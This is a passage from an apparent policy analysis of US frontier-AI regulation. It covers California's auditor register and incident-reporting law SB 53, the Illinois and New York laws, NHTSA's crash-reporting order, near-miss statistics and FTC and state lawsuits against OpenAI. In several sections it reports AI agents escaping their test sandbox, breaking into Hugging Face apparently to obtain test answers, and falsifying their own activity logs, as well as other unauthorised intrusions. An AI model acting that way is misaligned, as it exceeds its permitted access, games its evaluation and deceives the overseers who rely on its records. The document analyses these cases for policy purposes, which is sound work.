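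Some bias auditors would like to move into frontier auditing, or at least to have a role under the new rules. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, supported California's plan for a register of AI auditors (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). Eticas supported the companion bill, SB 813. Two of its staff had earlier described the software they built for Local Law 144 audits (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Support for a bill doesn't show that a company can test whether a model could hack into a bank. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has 48 authors from places such as METR, Apollo Research and universities, but none from BABL AI or Eticas. A bias auditor might still join a frontier audit as a subcontractor, since Brundage and colleagues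 expect few organisations to have all the necessary skills.

The independence rules are much more alike. Under New York's rules, an auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. California's new register imposes similar restrictions. But the two sets of rules may be similar because both draw on accountancy. California treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional code, which suggests that its legislators had accountancy in mind.

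The idea that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own AI clearly spread. The committee lists California bills that at some stage contained audit duties for automated decisions, biased health software, companion chatbots and frontier models. By July 2026 the legislature had enacted none of these duties. In a letter on the register bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations reasonably objected that there were no comprehensive standards for AI audits or for auditors' conduct.

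### California registers the auditors

California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that go some way towards meeting that complaint.

SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them, covering their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and set out how it would suspend or remove one. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a past audit of that system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

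The more ambitious version before the committee in July would have set up a seven-member commission to write two tiers of safety standards. The final law mostly covers who may call themselves a state-designated verifier and does much less to define a safe model.

AB 1405 regulates a broader group. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and they must keep their evidence for ten years. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators dropped a rule that would have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit.

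Neither law requires developers to be audited, and this is explicit in SB 813. The dates may come earlier. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, gives May 2027 as the deadline for SB 813's criteria and describes an executive order of 18 September that told agencies to speed up both laws and to recommend by mid-November whether independent verification should become mandatory.

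These laws are the best support for the stepping-stone claim in the history of AI auditing. AB 1405 does not distinguish between hiring tools and frontier models, so the same register of auditors could serve a law on either. If California later requires frontier audits, it will already have a list of auditors, rules for their conduct and a way to remove bad ones. That would answer the objection that helped to block earlier bills. However, the register has not opened, and it will do little to increase the number of people who can do the audits. Its origins are also mixed, since it followed failed proposals on both present harms and catastrophic risk.

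### Illinois audits the developers

Illinois did impose a duty to audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the frontier laws of California and New York. The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, and the fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first fine could therefore cost a developer no more than a level 2 audit.

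Evidence from New York and Illinois weighs against the stepping-stone claim. New York, the state with the best-known bias audits, passed an audit requirement in its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of negotiation and industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Illinois had taken a different approach to hiring. Its amended Human Rights Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires employers to give notice of AI and forbids them to use it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). So experience with bias audits was neither necessary nor sufficient for a frontier audit law. Bias audits could still have had a smaller influence, since this comparison covers only two states and New York's bias audits are required by a city, not the state.

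### Weak audits and the lessons of failure

A critic might say that an audit like New York's is worse than no audit. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.95 may trust a tool that the auditor never ran, and a legislator may believe that the problem is under control. The danger would be greater with frontier models, where a clean result from a three-week test could persuade people to rely on a system whose most dangerous abilities nobody had found. Illinois's law has some of this weakness, because its audits mainly check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with modest standards could do well.

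The usual reply is that drafters learn from a failed first law. On paper, Illinois corrects several of New York's mistakes. It puts the duty on the developer, which controls the system, and bases coverage partly on revenue rather than on each company's account of how it makes decisions. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need and must disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full reports. AB 1405 adds a requirement that auditors list any material gaps in their access.

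But there is little sign that these corrections came from New York's experience. The Californian committee's history of AI audits covers an airline booking program, software for predicting reoffending and Twitter's tool for cropping photographs, but doesn't mention Local Law 144. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those in Europe's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on children's online safety. Drafters of frontier laws seem to have learned mainly from other frontier bills. The most likely source of the corrections is an early version of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law, which included a yearly audit by an outsider with the same right to see whatever was reasonably necessary.

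The lessons of Local Law 144 have been easier to trace within its own field. The city's department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino described their experience to help other cities and states draft similar laws, but their advice concerns demographic data, impact ratios and other matters specific to bias.

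AB 1405 may repeat one of New York's faults. The Californian agency can investigate an auditor only after somebody reports a violation, much as the city's department waited for complaints. The auditor must give its report to the audited company, but nobody has to publish it. A company that has received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and few other people will know enough to do so. Reports might be most likely to come from whistleblowers inside the audit firm, whom the law protects.

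Learning from failure also takes time. The Comptroller's findings appeared four years after the city passed Local Law 144 and almost two and a half years after enforcement began. If a similar review came as long after Illinois's frontier audits start in 2028, it would appear in mid-2030.

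## Does incident reporting catch warnings of catastrophe?

An incident report can reach a regulator within a day of something going wrong, while an auditor may visit once a year. Reporting also looks easy to extend from present harms to catastrophic risks, since companies could use the same form to report a dented car or a model that has hacked into a bank.

The designers of a reporting system must decide who must report, which events trigger a report, how soon it is due, who reads it, and what the reader can do next. A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective. A report required only after a death comes too late to prevent that death, and a full, prompt report does little good if the official who reads it can't ask follow-up questions.

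### The American order on automated-driving crashes

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers, suppliers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covered automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company couldn't avoid reporting it because the software had handed back control at the last moment. It also counted regardless of who was at fault. Companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow truck, or a pedestrian or cyclist, and they had to send an update ten days later. Operators of automated driving systems also had to report every other crash monthly,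 however minor.

NHTSA did this without a new statute, using powers that Congress had granted to deal with defects in ordinary cars. It could follow up a worrying report with an investigation or a recall. These powers did carry over, but only from one road danger to another.

The order's hardest test came on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that staff tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection but did not tell them what it showed.

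California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports, and paid $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

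The fines were small for a company of that size. Losing the permits hurt far more, and a state agency that had no part in the federal order held the power to suspend them. Officials also had other ways to learn the truth, because the crash happened on a public street and there was a video. A developer's internal test has no bystanders, so a regulator would depend much more on the developer to report honestly.

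NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes, operators need not report minor crashes that cause $1,000 of damage or less, and towing alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. The regulator could make these changes without going back to Congress, and it could tighten the order in the same way.

### What California requires

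California's frontier law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but most of the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

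A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

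Catastrophic risk is defined separately as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

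The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally.

The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It has no power under the act to inspect the developer, demand its records or order it to stop. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. The public can also file reports through a Cal OES portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but few people could know about an event inside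 a laboratory.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a worrying trend before anyone is hurt, although the developer decides how to assess the risk and what to include.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

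At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that only one of the definition's four categories, the one on deception, could have covered the incident, and that each part of that category was doubtful. The other three require kinds of actual harm that didn't occur, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed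 the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly in treating it as covering this test. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the attack was so far from causing mass injury.

One of these doubts has weakened since the state's official gave his view. More than two weeks later, in late August, METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception. The sequence illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the definition, that a developer must report only if it already knows that a model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, even though officials want reports largely to find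 out such things.

Other events also fell outside the act. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not made public. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May. If the act had required a report on that activity, it would have been due by about mid-June, which might have given officials time to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face, though they might not have asked the right ones.

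A wider reporting trigger would not have been enough by itself, because the state would have received only a date and a short statement, less than OpenAI published voluntarily. Even METR and Redwood, with far better access, could examine only 18 days of activity and had agreed not to investigate the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. To learn whether OpenAI ignored earlier warnings, someone would need the power to demand its records, as NHTSA can with a carmaker. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which may get the state some of these answers.

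### Why a clean record proves so little

An empty file at the Office of Emergency Services might seem reassuring. A short calculation shows how little comfort it should give.

Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. A trial might be one frontier model in use for one year. The probability that n trials all pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

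(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the 95% upper bound on the rate.

After 100 model-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is about 3% per model-year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the threshold in SB 53, that record is compatible with an expected loss of $30 million per model-year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a regulator would need 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. A fleet can reach that total because it may drive millions of miles in a month, but there are far fewer frontier models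 than cars, so model-years accumulate more slowly.

The formula also makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that all the trials are alike. If a new model can do things that none of its predecessors could, years of safe use of weaker models provide very little evidence about its safety, and the regulator has to start again with a small n.

Near misses offer a way round this. Imagine, with invented numbers, that an agent leaves its test environment in one test out of 50, that one escape in ten leads to a break-in at another organisation, and that one break-in in 200 does catastrophic damage. Catastrophe then follows from one test in 100,000. After 1,000 tests, a regulator can expect:

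| Event | Expected number in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Escape from the test environment | 20 |
| Break-in at another organisation | 2 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 |

A regulator that collects reports only of catastrophes will almost certainly receive none, and can then conclude only that the rate of catastrophes is probably below 0.3%. With reports of escapes, it could estimate how often the first step happens and notice if the number doubled the following year.

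This works only if the law makes the escapes reportable. The regulator also needs to know how many tests the companies ran, because 20 escapes in 1,000 tests and 20 in a million call for different responses, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to report that number either. Voluntary disclosure can't fill the gap. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped. The others might have had better containment, or they might have kept quiet. A company that volunteers information also attracts scrutiny that its more secretive competitors avoid.

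Near misses provide only limited evidence about catastrophic risk. In the chain above, disaster begins with an escape, but it might begin another way, such as with a person using a model to design a weapon. Evidence from older industries is mixed on whether small accidents predict large ones. A regulator would still need to collect reports of small events to find out whether they are poor predictors.

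The practical objection is that if every odd result in a laboratory were reportable, engineers would spend their time on forms and officials would miss the important reports. Arnold and Llerena reply that current reports take companies so little effort that the law could require many more. They would have developers report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in biology or cyberattack, or the failure of a safeguard. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later, and less urgent events could go into a periodic report. They also want agencies to be able to adjust the list of reportable events, as NHTSA did with its order. The number of incidents so far does not suggest that officials would be overwhelmed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading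 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, and a small office could read that many reports.

### Product safety or political compromise?

California's law on catastrophic risk mostly applies only after somebody gets hurt. Its drafters may have taken over the habits of product safety, in which regulators usually learn of a defect when it injures a customer. That would support the lock-in objection, since ideas made for present harms would have distorted a law meant for catastrophic risk. Alternatively, the drafters may have begun with a wider definition and given it up to get the bill passed.

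Some evidence supports the first explanation. SB 53 followed the recommendations of a working group that the governor had set up. The group's report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called for "adverse event reporting", a term familiar from medicine. The legislature's findings in the bill describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, as one would describe it for a drug or a household appliance. From early on, some categories of incident also required that harm had occurred.

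But the drafts themselves favour the second explanation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that July, sets out the definition as it then stood. Three of the four categories were wider than in the final act:

| Event | July 2025 draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
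| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July draft would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control and imposed costs on another company, which might well count as financial or property damage. The falsified logs would have been strong evidence of deception.

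The committee's September analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". It also lists dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Two industry groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright, and three more opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

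Some of the wider wording remains in the act's whistleblower provisions, which define a critical safety incident separately and still include theft of weights that damages property. The drafters may have had a reason for the difference, but it looks more as if they changed one definition and not the other.

Legislators had also written triggers for near misses into earlier bills. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the attack. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar trigger in June 2025.

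The drafting record supports political compromise as the main cause. It doesn't show who asked for the harm requirement, and the legislators were negotiating with the governor as well as with industry. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". Product safety may still have played a smaller part, by making "only if someone is hurt" seem like a natural way to narrow the rule. But the legislators had a better trigger in the draft and gave it up in negotiations, so they weren't stuck with an old rule. That kind of compromise is a problem for any frontier law, whether or not a state has regulated present harms first.

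### How one definition spread to three states

The compromise spread to New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that aligned it more closely with SB 53, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law its legislators had modelled on the other two. Illinois's governor signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three laws define a critical safety incident identically.

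The states differ more in how they handle a report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's developers must report to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's have 15 days from discovery. A belief comes sooner than a confirmed discovery, so the real gap may be larger than the difference between the two deadlines. In Illinois, the emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general. The state's yearly audits might also find an escape that the developer had no duty to report.

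None of this would have required anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face. New York's shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events, and an Illinois auditor might arrive many months after such an event.

There is a reasonable case for what the three states did. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A shared definition is also easier for companies to follow, and may make it easier for Congress to adopt a national one. However, the states copied a definition that nobody had yet tried on a real event, and fixing it now requires three legislatures to act instead of one. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer each year, but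 not its definition of a critical safety incident.

### California's second attempt

The attack quickly changed the politics. By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which told state agencies to prepare new safety plans and revived parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order also sped up the two laws on auditors and asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

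The state published the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and have the state, not the companies, set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. Developers would need a verified plan for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

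If the legislature enacted all of this, an official who read a report of an escape could send in an independent tester and, in the worst case, have the model switched off. These powers would address more of the weaknesses in SB 53 than a longer list of reportable events would. But they are proposals, and the last time Californian legislators proposed a wide trigger and mandatory audits, they lost both within two months.

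Eight days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase that the *International AI Safety Report* had used in 2025. If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law obliges companies to produce the evidence on which later laws can rest. Some of the writers helped with the governor's earlier report, so they are defending an approach they worked on.

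This is a version of the stepping-stone claim, in which a modest first law prepares the way for a stronger one. Events since July partly fit it. California had an office to consult, a statute to amend and a group of legislators who understood the subject, and it went from a public scandal to detailed proposals in four months. But the evidence that prompted it to act came from a company that had caught intruders in its own network, from OpenAI's decision to explain itself, and from researchers OpenAI chose to let in, rather than through the reporting system. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. That figure is a guess, but it is a reminder that the modest first step meant some delay.

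Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect the state's early choices to shape how it manages AI risks for years. One of the first results will be a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, which the office must produce from 1 January 2027. Under the office's current reading of the act, the attack on Hugging Face would not be included.

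## Do consumer-protection cases create powers over frontier developers?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's Office of Emergency Services had no power under SB 53 to demand the company's records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, could demand records, and in October 2026 it did so from both OpenAI and Anthropic under Congress's 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

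A company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It would have an easy case against a developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers when the developer's own tests had shown otherwise.

A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company said about it. Since 1994 the statute has defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

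The FTC's main instruments differ in what triggers them and what they can make a company do:

| Instrument | When the FTC can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market study | Without suspecting anyone of breaking the law | Companies must answer written questions |
| Civil investigative demand | While investigating a possible violation | A company or person must hand over documents, answer questions or testify |
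| Order | After a settlement, or after the FTC wins its case | The company must stop or start doing particular things, often for 20 years |

The FTC's studies and demands produce only information, and if a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. An order changes what the company may do. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but a company that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

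### What the earlier AI cases established

According to the FTC, the photo-storage company Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was already on and they couldn't turn it off. The company also used faces from their photographs to develop recognition software for businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photographs, as well as data it should not have kept. Deleting only the photographs would have let the company keep most of what it had gained from them.

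In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. This case rested on a children's privacy statute, so the FTC no longer had to show that a company had broken a promise to demand that it delete a model.

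The threat of model deletion would certainly matter to a frontier developer, but whether the FTC could demand it depends on where the training data came from, not on how dangerous the model is. The FTC could demand the deletion of a harmless model trained on misused photographs, but not of a model that could hack a bank, if the developer had obtained the data lawfully. Deletion also does little once a developer has published the weights. Everalbum and WW both settled, so no judge in either case had to decide whether to order deletion over the company's objections.

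The Rite Aid case of 2023 comes closer to the concerns of frontier safety. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and thousands of false matches led its staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. The FTC called this unfair, mainly because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The case showed that the FTC could treat careless use of an AI system as unlawful in itself and bar a company from using the system. But the ban came after customers had been harmed, and it covered only Rite Aid's use of face recognition for surveillance.

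Also in 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about ChatGPT. According to the law firm FKKS, the agency was particularly interested in advertising claims, but it also asked what data OpenAI had used for training and how it assessed risk and safety before releasing a new language model. It also asked about complaints of harms that OpenAI had itself listed as "safety challenges" for GPT-4. So an investigation into reputations and personal data also covered OpenAI's pre-release tests. It does not seem to have led to a public case against OpenAI.

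In September 2025 the FTC turned to a market study, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children and teenagers from the harmful effects of companion chatbots and how they make money from users' attention. Axios reporter Ashley Gold pointed out in *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* that not much might change unless the agency then acted against particular conduct.

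The study nevertheless used a tool that could be valuable against catastrophic risk. The FTC could ask every frontier developer that does business in the United States how many tests it has run, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Reports under SB 53 don't include that figure. The FTC would have to justify such a study as an inquiry into business conduct, and its staff would have to know which tests to ask about.

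### The 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation began before OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The attack therefore can't have prompted the investigation, although it soon became part of the background.

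On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Her source said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. The mix of documents suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, since it could compare the companies' public statements with their own records.

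Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the early reports. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its legal risks. It warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. No public charges against either company have followed.

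FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. He has also accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. These views are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the investigation is mainly about dangerous models or about companies that exaggerate the danger for commercial reasons. The FTC could build a deception case on either.

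This is the best evidence so far that powers meant for ordinary consumer harms can be used to get information from a frontier developer. An agency with no AI statute sent detailed demands about incidents that California's frontier law had not required developers to report. It is less clear whether this supports the stepping-stone claim, because the FTC could have sent the same demands without the Everalbum or Rite Aid cases. Earlier cases may have helped in a smaller way, since by 2026 the agency had already questioned OpenAI once about its pre-release safety checks, and those questions would be a useful draft for a second set.

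### Eight states ask for more

On the day the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it had encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice.

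The states then extend this familiar argument to frontier risks. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research as evidence of a false appearance of safety. They also cite the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), an unusual phrase in a consumer-protection case.

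The remedies the states want are more ambitious still. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation under its deceptive trade practices law, which is an ordinary remedy. But according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026), it also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the suits include the demand about self-improving models.

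These requests developed quickly. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) began the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June. It names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent, among other things. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) records. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) to OpenAI is part of an investigation under that state's deceptive trade practices law. By September, Florida wanted a court to halt ChatGPT's development while its case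 went on.

Offices that began with children and chatbots were trying to control the testing of frontier models within about four months. They could draw on their experience with social media. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. Bernard and Hendrix find many of the same claims in the new suits, such as that the product manipulates users to keep their attention. Legal theories carried over from social media to AI, and the offices' confidence probably did as well.

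Winning an order to halt model testing would be much harder than requesting one, however. If a state proves that OpenAI lied about safety, the natural remedy is an order to stop lying, with penalties and perhaps refunds. A judge would probably have to find the testing itself unlawful before halting it. Iowa's separate claim might matter more to that finding than all the allegations about advertising.

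Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states also accuse OpenAI of public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community's health or safety. Courts have disagreed about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of a lawful product.

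OpenAI says that ChatGPT has protections for younger users and that the company wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Calling for industry-wide policies suits a defendant, but it does identify a weakness of governing by lawsuit, since a court order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google. Because nine state courts, including Florida's, are considering similar claims, the rulings might not even bind OpenAI in the same way everywhere.

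### A company that has told no lies and hurt nobody

Consumer-protection law is harder to apply to a developer that has made no false promise and whose model has not yet injured a consumer. The Institute for Law and AI's survey of existing federal powers over frontier models includes the FTC's consumer-protection authority, along with powers such as the Defense Production Act and export controls. Congress wrote these laws for other purposes, so much depends on how the FTC's definitions apply to such a developer.

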